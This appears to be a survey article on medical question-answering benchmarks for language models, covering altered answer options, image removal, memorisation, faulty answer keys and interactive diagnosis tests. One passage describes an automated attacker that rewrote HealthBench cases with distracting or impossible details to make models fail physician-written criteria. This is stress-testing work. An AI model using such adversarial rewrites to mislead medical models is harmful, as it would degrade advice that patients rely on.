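| GPT-5-mini | 80.8–90.6% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.8–87.1% | 63.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2–89.0% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 47.5–72.0% | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 47.2–72.1% | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 40.7–69.9% | 5.9% | 3.3% |

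All six models did worst when the right answer was missing. They may normally pick the most plausible option without checking whether it is correct. If so, they earn some of their usual marks only because the right answer looks better than three poor alternatives.

But the scores also depend on how willing a model is to choose "none". MedGemma 4B scored 5.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have avoided that option almost regardless of the question. MediPhi-3.8B scored 25.1% here, yet in the Polish exams a small model of the same name gained marks from a similar change because it tended to choose "none". Such a preference can make a model look fragile in one test and robust in another, and neither result is strong evidence of its medical ability.

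The substitution can also make the answer key debatable. Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Removing the best step may leave a second-best that a sensible doctor would still choose. The chlamydia question still has a clear answer after the change because its other options are poor, but a question about which of four reasonable drugs to try first might not.

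Another weakness of these tests is that a model may fail the altered question because it never knew the answer. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* by drawing samples of 100 questions from those that all five of their larger models had already answered correctly. When they replaced the right answer with "None of the above", every model still got many of the questions wrong. They then left that option out and told the models to reply "none of the above" if nothing on the list was correct. Most models did so less than 40% of the time.

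The models probably did not fail for lack of knowledge, since they had chosen the right answers when those answers were listed. A strong tendency to choose something from the list explains the failures better. That tendency would matter in practice if a doctor asked a model to choose among three drugs and none was safe for the patient.

### Consistency across versions

Cocchieri and colleagues argue that accuracy means little unless a model gives the same answer when the format changes, so they count the questions a model answers correctly in all seven versions. GPT-5-mini did this for 58.0% of questions, although its average score across versions was 84.4%. The larger general models did better than the small ones, and medical training did not help. MedGemma 4B was correct on all seven versions for 3.3% of questions, compared with 6.3% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on.

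GPT-5-mini's 58.0% rate of answering all seven versions correctly is less alarming than it sounds, because one version accounts for most of the shortfall. The model scored 64.1% when the right answer was missing, and it could not be correct on all seven versions more often than on the hardest one. If its errors on each version had been unrelated, it would have been correct on all seven only about 29% of the time. Its errors instead tended to fall on the same questions, which suggests gaps in its knowledge more than random instability. Some inconsistency may also come from chance rather than format, because the larger reasoning models answered each version only once, at settings that let their answers vary from run to run.

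Other researchers found large drops in scores when they removed the answer options, but in *ReMedQA*, GPT-5-mini lost only about 5 points and some small models improved. This may be because Cocchieri and colleagues discarded questions that depended on their options, reworded the rest, and used a second judge model to accept valid answers that matched no option.

Wen and colleagues found a sharper divide between large and small models when they shuffled the options. Large models mostly kept their original answers, while small ones often changed them. The researchers conclude that the small models had memorised answers instead of applying knowledge. But a preference for a particular letter could produce the same result, as it did for Gemma 3 4B in the triage tests.

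Next, they lengthened the list to 26 options by adding answers from other questions. This made the large models without built-in reasoning somewhat less consistent, and the small models much less so. The change is medically reasonable because a doctor's list of possible diagnoses isn't limited to four.

In another test, the researchers showed a model one answer and asked whether it was true or false. Most large models recognised the correct answer when the other options were visible. Without them, two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, became much less consistent. The researchers suggest that further reasoning can compound a model's mistake when that context is missing. A simpler possibility is that "the most likely diagnosis" is hard to judge as true or false without knowing the alternatives.

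Models can be fragile on open-ended questions too. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an automated attacker that altered 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The attacker looked for cases where a model had met a criterion, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote them to make the model fail that criterion, for example by adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible detail. All six models in this test proved fragile, and the best model in the study had scored only 42% before any attack.

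This evidence is useful to anyone who hopes that removing the options will also remove the problem. But an attacker that designs each change to cause a failure will find more failures than would arise from ordinary variation between patients. Its success rate indicates that weak points exist, and gives much less information about how often a doctor would run into one.

### Removing and swapping images

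Researchers can also test for shortcuts by removing the images from questions that include them. One series of stress tests did this with case quizzes published in *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy on 1,141 *JAMA* questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Clinicians who reviewed the question sets found that the text was enough to answer most of the *JAMA* questions, so the small drop is not evidence of a shortcut.

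A stronger test used NEJM questions that the researchers chose because the answer depends on the image. Each had five options, so a model should have scored about 20% without the image. In a separate test, the researchers replaced only the image, using one that supported a different option. A model that relied on the image should have switched to that option and scored as well as before.

| Model | Image needed: with image | Image needed: without image | Swap test: original image | Swap test: new image |
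|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Four of the five models scored well above chance without the image. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% because it often refused to choose. Refusing is arguably the best response to a question about a missing scan, but it earns no credit on an exam.

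The wrong options seem to have provided much of the clue. When the researchers replaced them one at a time, GPT-5's score without the image fell steadily, reaching exactly 20.0% when all four had been replaced. With the image, replacing all four raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because the new options were easier to reject. The original options may have helped by narrowing down the type of disease, or the models may have remembered these published quizzes from training.

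The swap test is harder to interpret. GPT-5's score fell by almost 32 points, and the researchers take such drops as a sign that models rely on remembered links between images and answers. But the written case still described a patient with the original disease. A doctor whose patient's history points to one diagnosis and whose scan points to another might reasonably trust the history, or ask whether the scan belongs to someone else, so ignoring the new image may not always have been a mistake. The test does show that text can outweigh an image in these models' answers, which is a concern for anyone using them to read scans.

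These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effects may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whether people would also struggle

An altered question may be harder or stranger than the original. If doctors also lost 25 points when the right answer was removed, the drop in models' scores would be evidence about the question more than about how models reason. Giving doctors the altered questions would help check this, but few researchers have done so. Griot and colleagues had two physicians answer the Glianorex questions. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Cocchieri and colleagues had human test-takers. In the image tests, clinicians rated how much reasoning and visual detail each question set requires, but those ratings don't show how well clinicians would answer if an image was swapped.

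Wen and colleagues expect people to do well on their altered questions. They argue that human candidates are limited mainly by memory, whereas models store a great deal of information but apply it unreliably. They concede that exam habits can mislead people, and they expect human candidates would also become quite inconsistent if an examiner added "none of the above" to a question but left the right answer in place. Their main prediction is plausible for shuffled options, since moving an answer from B to D does not change the medical question. It is less certain for "none of the above", because a candidate must be confident that every other option is wrong.

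The objection has little force against tests that hide the question or the image. The right comparison there is chance, regardless of how people would score, because a model that scores above chance has reached some answers without the hidden material. However, these tests show only that a clue was available. A model that can use a clue when it has nothing else may still reason from the patient's findings when they are included.

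## What it means to say the question sets have been heavily optimised

The MedR-Bench paper compares oracle diagnosis, in which a model receives every recorded finding and must name the disease, to multiple-choice question sets that developers have heavily optimised for. "Heavily optimised" can mean four things. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. Developers may also have trained a model on similar questions, adjusted prompts and methods until the test score rose, or tried several versions and published the best result.

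A model can score by remembering the test only if the test questions leaked into its training data. Training on similar questions may teach it real medicine, exam habits or both. Tuning the method, such as the wording of the prompt, can raise the score without changing the model. Selective reporting changes only which results readers see.

### Leaked test questions

MedQA and MedMCQA are public and widely copied online, so the web text used to train a model could easily contain their questions. That includes the MedMCQA validation questions, which most researchers use and whose answers anyone can download.

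Developers who check their own training data tend to report little overlap with test questions. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a medical model, compared the model's training examples with several test sets and found 12 suspiciously similar pairs. Eight shared only stock phrases, such as the opening description of a 45-year-old man. Removing the training examples in the other four pairs did not change the results.

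A stronger sign of a leak comes from MMLU, the general exam collection. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an experiment in which researchers hid one wrong option from each question and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time. Knowing a subject helps a model find the right answer, but helps much less in guessing which wrong answers an examiner wrote.

Developers usually look for leaked test questions by matching text. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the Med-PaLM 2 paper, counted a test question as overlapping if the whole question, or any run of 512 characters from it, appeared in a training document. The search ignored the answer options because a copy might list them in a different order. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), which describes the medical model Meditron, reports removing a training question if 80% of its eight-word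 sequences also appeared in the test questions.

These searches find copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. They also require the training data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Even developers may check only part of it. *MedAgent-R1*, for example, searched the examples it had added, not the much larger body of text the underlying model had learned from earlier.

### Training on similar questions

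Designers of exam question sets often intend models to be trained on them. MedMCQA includes about 183,000 training questions. Pal and colleagues kept a question out of the validation and test portions if its wording was more than 90% similar to another question's.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained Meditron-7B on the MedQA training questions, and its score on the test questions rose from 27.0% to 47.1%. Remembering the training questions cannot directly explain the rise, because the test used different ones. But 27% is close to what guessing would give, so the model probably learned both some medicine and how to handle this kind of question.

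The researchers also deleted an answer option from each question and asked models to supply it. Med-Llama-3-8B, trained on MedQA questions, reproduced the missing option word for word about 15% of the time. Llama 3, the general model it is based on, did so 6.5% of the time. The original LLaMA, whose published fine-tuning data include no MedQA questions, did so 2.8% of the time, a rough estimate of how often a weaker model can guess the wording. Models trained on exam questions therefore memorise some of them.

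Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, trained two small models directly for the multiple-choice format, using about 16,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and rewarding the models for choosing the correct letter. A correct letter with written reasoning earned 1 point, a correct letter without reasoning 0.5, and a wrong letter with reasoning 0.1. They then continued training on the questions that a model had failed in all five attempts, plus half as many that it had answered correctly.

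The training improved more than exam scores. When Vitabile and colleagues applied the full recipe to a different small model, its average on seven closed-ended medical sets rose from 28.4% to 52.2%, and its score on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health conversations, rose from 7.0 to 58.0. The recipe also included millions of synthetic examples with explanations written by a much larger medical model, so the exam questions may account for little of the HealthBench gain.

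Developers can optimise a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions. *MedLLM* (2026) trained a model with fewer than a billion parameters on text selected for its similarity to MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, and found no exact copies of test questions in that text. The model improved on PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies the evidence, but despite this selection it stayed near the bottom of the scale on the other two.

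Researchers disagree about whether medical training helps models beyond the exams. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, compared models across 168 published clinical evaluations and found no substantial advantage for medically trained models over general ones of similar size. They suggest that the medical models may have overfitted, learning the peculiarities of exam-style data. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested newer medical models on a suite of 30 question sets and tasks and found that they outperformed their general counterparts. The suite includes MedQA and MedMCQA, which medical models commonly train on, but also tasks such as medical calculations and writing clinical notes. The overfitting explanation is plausible for the older models but less convincing for the newer ones.

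### Tuning methods and choosing results

Google's Med-Gemini is a well-documented case of a method built around an exam. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes how the model answered each MedQA question several times. If its answers differed too much, it generated three web searches to resolve the differences, read the results and answered again, for up to four rounds. Its score rose with each round of search, from 87.2% to 91.1%. Training on its own successful explanations of MedQA training questions had already added 3.2 points.

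Searching when uncertain is sensible, and it also improved Med-Gemini's performance on difficult published cases that required an open-ended diagnosis. The 91.1% is a fair score for the whole system, but it overstates how well the model would do for a doctor who typed in the question and got one answer without a search.

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* lists the previous record as 90.2%. That score also came from an elaborate method, which combined GPT-4 with a prompting system called Medprompt. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer directly, it scored 78.6%. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-4, so prompting may not account for the whole difference of almost 12 points.

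Developers sometimes use the same test to make a design decision and to report the outcome. Vitabile and colleagues chose the large model that would write their training explanations by comparing three candidates on the question sets they later used for their final scores. With only three candidates, this probably inflated the scores very little. The risk grows with the number of options a developer tries. Nananukul and Kejriwal illustrate this with majority votes among their twelve main models. A vote of all twelve scored 88.0% across the four question sets, slightly below the best single model at 88.3%. But there are 495 ways to choose four models from twelve, and the best of those groups scored 89.4%. The researchers warn that they could identify it only after seeing the answers.

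Selective reporting is harder to prove because readers can't see the results that were left out. The label "best model" is one sign of it. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024) compared Google's Gemini Pro, which scored 67.0% on MedQA, with "best model" scores for Med-PaLM 2, including its 86.5% on MedQA. A reader who sees only the 86.5% may not realise it is the highest of several results for different versions of the system.

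Kim and Yoon provide indirect evidence on a larger scale. They looked for the scores of 138 models on nine medical question sets in papers, technical reports and the documents that developers release with their models. They could not find 42.4% of the scores. Developers may have withheld poor results, or they may never have run the tests, especially if the model was not meant for medicine. Selective reporting could therefore have been common, but the missing scores don't show how often it happened.

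### Rebuilding a hidden question from its options

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, so they test for memorisation through the models' behaviour. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four options from a question, told it what kind of exam they came from, and asked it to write the question. They then used another model to judge whether the new question tested the same thing as the original.

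The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, rebuilt 26.8% of the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. GPT-5.6 Luna rebuilt 25.9%, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%. The judge seems to have been strict enough, since it accepted none of 156 deliberately mismatched pairs. It also accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions.

Models also scored higher on the questions they could rebuild:

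| Test format | Mean accuracy, rebuilt questions | Mean accuracy, other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

The advantage is roughly 1.8 to 1 with or without the answer options when measured in odds (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The gap appears to double without the options mostly because scores with them are already close to 100%, which leaves little room for a large gap.

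Most correct answers were nevertheless on questions that the models could not rebuild, partly because there were many more of those questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus failed to rebuild 73.2% of the questions but answered 88.0% of those correctly, or about 64% of the whole set. It both rebuilt and correctly answered only 25.2% of the set. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 55.9% of the set without being able to rebuild the questions, and both rebuilt and correctly answered 6.9%.

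These figures allow a rough estimate of how much memorisation could have raised scores. Suppose that models had memorised every question they rebuilt and that this explains their higher accuracy on those questions. Without that advantage, they would have scored 81.0% on them, as they did on the others, and their overall average would have fallen from 82.3% to 81.0%. Their average without answer options would have fallen from 50.9% to 48.4%. Both losses are small compared with the 31-point drop when the researchers removed the options.

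The estimate assumes that rebuilding a question reveals memory of it, which is doubtful because a model may fail to rebuild a question it has seen and can often infer one it hasn't. Given the names of four nerves in the arm, for example, it might reasonably guess that the question describes an injury and asks which nerve is damaged. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model examine 120 successful reconstructions twice. Both times, it judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. However, this check could easily have missed signs of memory, because the models rebuilding the questions had been told to keep them short and not to invent patient details.

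The researchers therefore tried a more direct test, giving the models the first half of each of 180 longer questions and asking them to write the rest. In one version they named the question set and asked for the exact original wording, and in the other they said only that the text was from a medical exam question. The completions were equally close to the real text in both versions. Nearly word-for-word completions were rare, at 10 of 2,160 when the prompt named the set and 4 of 2,160 when it did not.

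Difficulty could also explain the accuracy gap, because a question on an easy, familiar topic is easier both to answer and to rebuild from its options. Among models given the same question, those that had rebuilt it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly than those that had not. The gap therefore reflects differences between questions. Difficulty is the most likely difference, although some questions may also appear on so many websites that every model has learned them.

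A model may have seen a question even if it cannot reconstruct it. A person may recognise a quiz question and remember its answer without being able to recite the question from the four choices, and a model could do something similar. The 1.3-point estimate is therefore not an upper limit. The reconstruction test gives no sign that memory mostly explains the scores, but a more sensitive test might detect more of it.

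### Exams written after training

A model cannot have memorised an exam written after its training ended. If memorisation accounts for much of its score, it should do worse on such exams than on older ones of the same kind. Researchers cannot make this comparison with MedQA, because the whole set dates from 2020 or earlier and every current model was trained later.

Researchers can use national exams that appear every year to compare models' scores on questions from before and after their training. *PersianMedQA* (2025) reports such a comparison for Iranian medical residency exams from 2011 to 2024. Scores remained steady on the 2023 and 2024 exams, which came after most of the models were trained.

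The Iranian questions, however, came from official PDF files that web crawlers could not easily reach, and an online search for a small sample of them found few copies. If the older exams were not in the training data either, the models had no advantage on them over the newer ones, so the steady scores are weak evidence about sets as widely copied as MedQA.

Lasik and colleagues also report little evidence of contamination in the Polish exams, even though their best model's score fell sharply when they altered the format. A model can therefore depend heavily on an exam's format while showing little sign of having memorised the exam.

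*MedAgent-R1* tested its model on 100 new questions that collaborating physicians wrote from 2025 guideline changes. The model scored 73.0% on them, compared with an average of 75.1% on the established sets. This result is too weak to rule out inflation through memorisation, although the paper concludes that it does. A score of 73 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64% to 81%, and nobody knows whether the new questions were as hard as the old ones.

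Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) renew their question set, *LiveMedBench*, every week with cases from four online medical communities where verified doctors reply. A program turns each doctor's advice into a list of criteria, and a model judge checks each tested model's open-ended answer against them. They tested 38 models when the set had 2,756 cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

On cases posted after their training ended, 32 of the 38 models scored lower than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points. Yan and colleagues say this confirms that contamination is a pervasive risk, but outdated knowledge would produce the same pattern, as would a run of harder cases. They tried to separate these explanations by letting six models look up medical literature for cases from January 2026:

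| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

The recovery suggests that the models lacked some current knowledge, but the researchers do not report how much lookup would have helped on the older cases. If it helped there too, the recovery is weak evidence of why the newer cases were harder. The judge is also imprecise, as its scores have a correlation of only 0.54 with physicians' scores. The study therefore does not rule out that contamination raised scores by a few points, but it does not support a much larger effect.

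*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) renews its question set twice a year from new case reports, with help from 239 physicians. It has 6,605 questions about 1,407 cases, and the best of 26 models reached a "case accuracy" of 35.7%. That figure may not be comparable with a score of 95% on MedQA. If a case counts as correct only when the model answers every question about it correctly, a model that gets 80% of individual questions right would complete only about 35% of cases, assuming its errors were unrelated. *MedXpertQA* (2025), an exam-style set newer than MedQA, lists OpenAI's o1 at 44.7% on its text questions and 96.0% on MedQA. Its designers set out to write harder questions, so the difference does not measure how much o1 had memorised.

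The best current estimate is that memorisation adds at most a few points to the leading models' exam scores. The evidence is indirect because the most convincing comparisons use exams other than MedQA. A fairer test would need new questions written by the same examiners and matched in difficulty to the old ones.

### Errors in the answer keys

Some questions have wrong answer keys or lack necessary information, and as scores approach 100%, these make up a growing share of the questions that models are marked wrong on. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives two examples. A question in MedExQA, another exam-style set, asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. Its answer key lists the glossopharyngeal nerve, but the correct answer is the trigeminal nerve, which supplies the main chewing muscles. A MedQA question about a 60-year-old man with an unusual skin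 condition depends on a picture that the text-only set leaves out.

The Med-Gemini team did the most thorough check of MedQA. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, at least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions and then assessed the official answer. By unanimous vote, they found missing information in 3.8% of the questions, probable errors in the answer key in 2.9%, and more than one correct answer in 0.7%. Excluding these questions, about 94 in total, raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%. Excluding questions by majority vote removed up to 20.9% of the set and raised the score to 92.9%.

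The first increase is surprisingly small. It implies that Med-Gemini had matched the key on roughly four in five of the questions that the physicians unanimously considered flawed. A missing picture may not have mattered, or the model may have correctly inferred what the examiner intended. It may also have memorised the official answer. Repeatedly choosing incorrect official answers would be a clear sign of memorisation, but the combined figures do not separate incorrect keys from missing pictures.

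Doubtful answer keys are much more common among the questions that models miss. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) selected 319 MedQA questions so that GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly according to the key. Clinicians in the second of two groups who reviewed them agreed with the key only about 54% of the time. That rate doesn't apply to MedQA as a whole, because the selection was deliberately difficult. Still, a strong model's disagreement with the key is weak evidence of a medical mistake.

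Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across their four sets that all twelve models missed. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the answer key. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to review the keys for all 107 questions, along with those for 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. It judged 65 of the 107 keys and 60 of the 445 to be wrong, outdated or open to dispute. It also checked 60 keys from questions that every model had answered correctly and found no fault with them. No clinician has confirmed these judgements, and language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Removing the 125 questions whose keys it faulted raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

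Flawed keys therefore have little effect on the comparison between a strong model and a weak one, but they can easily outweigh the differences among the leaders. On MedQA, the top two models of September 2026 each answered 1,205 questions correctly, only nine more than DeepSeek V4 Flash in fourth place, while physicians found about 94 questions in the set to be flawed. The top two missed only 68 questions each, so they must have matched the key on at least 26 or so of the flawed ones. A future model could reach 96%, a gain of about 17 questions, by matching more of the doubtful keys without knowing any more medicine.

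## Complete case descriptions compared with gathering the information

Even a new exam question with a correct answer key, which no model could have memorised, would still give the reader a complete case description. Its writer selects the findings, as in the chlamydia question, and leaves out almost everything else a clinic might have recorded. Paul Hager, a medical AI researcher, points out in *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* that exam writers design questions so that the information given leads to one correct answer.

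Knowing that the facts are sufficient helps the reader of a vignette a great deal, because they can stop looking for more. A doctor does not know whether the decisive finding is already in the notes or depends on a question nobody has asked. The choice of tests is also a clue, because if a vignette reports the level of a pancreatic enzyme, somebody probably suspected the pancreas.

Researchers can measure how much a complete case description helps a model by testing it on the same cases twice, once with all the findings provided and once where it has to ask for them. Comparing scores from unrelated tests is less informative. For example, *MTDiag* (2026) cites a review of 39 medical test sets in which models reached up to 90% on knowledge questions but only about 45% on diagnostic tasks closer to practice. Those tasks also used different cases and scoring, so the need to gather information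 may explain only part of the difference.

### Requesting tests on real hospital cases

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early large test of this kind. Its dataset, MIMIC-CDM, contains the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four diseases: appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). A model first read the history of the patient's illness, then could request a physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging reports until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In a second version of the test, it received all the relevant findings at once.

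| Model | All findings supplied | Findings requested by the model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |

All three are versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Rules protecting the hospital data prevented the researchers from sending it to OpenAI or Google, so they could not test GPT-4.

The models often failed to request the information they needed. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients. OASST checked pancreatic enzymes in only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, although their doctors had ordered such tests for all of them. The models also often made a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan.

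The models also had trouble using the findings. Given a laboratory result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat correctly identified only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. Models were often more accurate when given only one type of finding, such as the radiology report, even though this left out important facts. This shows how much a vignette's author helps by leaving things out, since the patients in MIMIC-CDM had about 150 laboratory results each. The models were also weak at recommending treatment, and even after a correct diagnosis they rarely recommended surgery to remove part of the bowel for patients whose bowel had perforated.

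Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients with all the findings in front of them and averaged 89%. The best model scored 73% when it was also given the findings. Hager also compares the doctors' 89% with the 54.9% that the best model scored when it had to gather the findings itself. The fair comparison is with the 73%, because neither the doctors nor the model had to gather the findings, only interpret them. The study did not test how well doctors would do if they had to request each test through the same system.

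These absolute scores are now mainly of historical interest, because a model that cannot tell whether a number is below a stated range is far weaker than the models that score 95% on MedQA. But researchers have also found the drop between the two versions of the test in newer models, where it is often larger.

### Turning vignettes into conversations

CRAFT-MD, a test in which models interview simulated patients, makes it possible to separate the effect of answer options from the effect of a complete case. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, started with 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. A second language model played the patient. It knew the vignette and answered the tested model's questions in everyday language. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, with and without four answer options.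 These are GPT-4's scores:

| What GPT-4 received | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vignette | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

Replacing the vignette with a conversation lowered GPT-4's score by about 19 points with answer options and 22 without. Removing the options lowered it by 33 points on vignettes and 36 in conversations. Together, the two changes lowered it from 82.0% to 26.4%, and removing the options accounts for roughly three-fifths of that drop of almost 56 points. Johri and colleagues warn that some of the vignettes had several possible diagnoses without the options, so the true effect of removing them is probably smaller.

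GPT-4 scored lower in conversations mostly because important facts never emerged, rather than because it failed to connect facts scattered across many short replies. The researchers tested this by condensing each conversation into a single paragraph, which raised GPT-4's score by only 4.2 points with answer options and 0.8 points without. Dermatologists who reviewed a sample of the conversations about skin diseases judged that GPT-4 had collected the full relevant history in 71% of them, and had stopped at a point where one diagnosis was clearly the most likely in only 53%.

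The last row of the table shows that answer options can conceal poor questioning. When given the options, GPT-4 scored 52.0% without asking the patient anything, and asking questions added less than 11 points. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Qwen3-30B. On cases from the MedQA test set, the model scored 58% when it had limited information and could not ask questions, and 86% when it had the full case. A model that scores about 60% on an interactive version of MedQA may therefore have learned very little from its questions.

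The dermatologists also diagnosed the skin vignettes themselves, scoring 86% with options and 87% without. This suggests that specialists may not need the options in the way models do, at least in their own field. Because the dermatologists were given the complete vignettes, these scores don't show how they would have done in the conversations.

CRAFT-MD may have made conversations unnecessarily hard. Its instructions listed symptoms, medical history, medications and family history as topics for the models to ask about, but not physical examinations or test results, which many MedQA vignettes include. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the experiment with questions from neurosurgery exams and added an agent to supply objective clinical data. Accuracy was again lower in conversations than with vignettes.

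Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *MedRoundsQA*, found larger drops in September 2026. They took 1,387 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and converted each into a structured record with 24 fields, such as symptoms and past illnesses. Fifteen models diagnosed each case twice without answer options, once from the whole record and once after a conversation of up to 20 turns with a simulated patient. The models lost between 13 and 39 points. Five of them illustrate the range:

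| Model | Complete record | Conversation | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 38.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 35.9 |
| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 24.8 |
| Phi-4 | 33.2% | 19.8% | 13.4 |

Phi-4 lost the fewest points mainly because it had fewer to lose. The best model in conversation was Kimi-K2.5, at 42%.

Asking more questions did not reliably make the models more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 18 turns on average and covered 30% of the fields in the record, but it was less accurate than GPT-4o, which covered only 10%. Accuracy usually stopped improving after 6 to 12 turns, even though the questions became more relevant. The models seem to have asked sensible questions that did little to distinguish between possible diseases. For the man with painful urination, asking how long the pain had lasted would be relevant,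 but asking about recent sexual partners would do much more to change the diagnosis.

Models can also lose accuracy by answering too soon. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models all the evidence in a case over several turns, so the models did not have to ask for anything. When the most striking evidence came early, models tended to commit to a diagnosis too soon. Saving that evidence for later turns prevented a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%. Asking for the diagnosis in a later turn also made the models' first answers more accurate. Some of the accuracy models lose in conversation may therefore come from poor timing, and developers could reduce that loss without teaching models to ask better questions.

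*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026), the newest and most realistic of these tests, turns 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The model starts with a one-sentence referral that gives the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. It can question a simulated patient or request a specific examination, blood test or scan, and it has up to 50 turns before it must give a diagnosis. A separate agent returns the result from the original case, including the actual image where there is one. This removes the main weakness of CRAFT-MD. Every model was still less accurate in these encounters than when it received the whole case.

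Ravenda and colleagues conclude that models reason well once they have the data and struggle mainly with knowing what to ask. In support, they report that weaker models closed much of the gap to the strongest when the right questions were asked. The conclusion is plausible, but a complete case also shows which tests the treating doctors considered worth doing. A model that receives the whole case benefits from that judgement, so the difference between its score on complete cases and its score when it must gather the information includes the value of the doctors' reasoning as well as the findings.

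### Starting from the patient's complaint

*DxDirector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed both the complete case description and the answer options. It used GPT-4o to reduce each of the 1,273 MedQA test questions to a vague complaint like one a patient might bring to a doctor. The tested model had to determine what other information it needed. When it needed an examination or a laboratory test, it asked a simulated physician, also played by GPT-4o, who looked up the result in the original case. The model then answered the exam question in its own words. Some questions asked for a diagnosis, and others for a treatment or the cause of a disease.

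The researchers' own model, DxDirector-7B, scored highest, at 50.88%. The medical model MedFound-176B, which has about 25 times as many parameters, scored 39.0%.

The 50.88% is far below the 94.7% that the best models of September 2026 scored on the same 1,273 questions, but the missing information explains only part of the difference. DxDirector-7B is also a small model based on Llama 2, and it was given no answer options. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, removing the options alone lowered the average MedQA score to 59.3%, although the models still had the whole vignette. Those were different models, so the gap between 59.3% and 50.88% does not isolate the effect of starting from a complaint either.

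DxDirector-7B's results are better evidence that developers can train models to gather information. Xu and colleagues converted 10,178 MedQA training questions into step-by-step investigations and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer with as little help from the physician as possible. On 1,500 real hospital cases, it scored 63.5%, compared with 47.3% for DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly 100 times its size. It requested about three examinations or tests per case, while the commercial models requested four to eight. However, GPT-4o helped write the training examples and also played the physician in the tests, which may have made the physician's replies easier for DxDirector-7B to use than for the other models.

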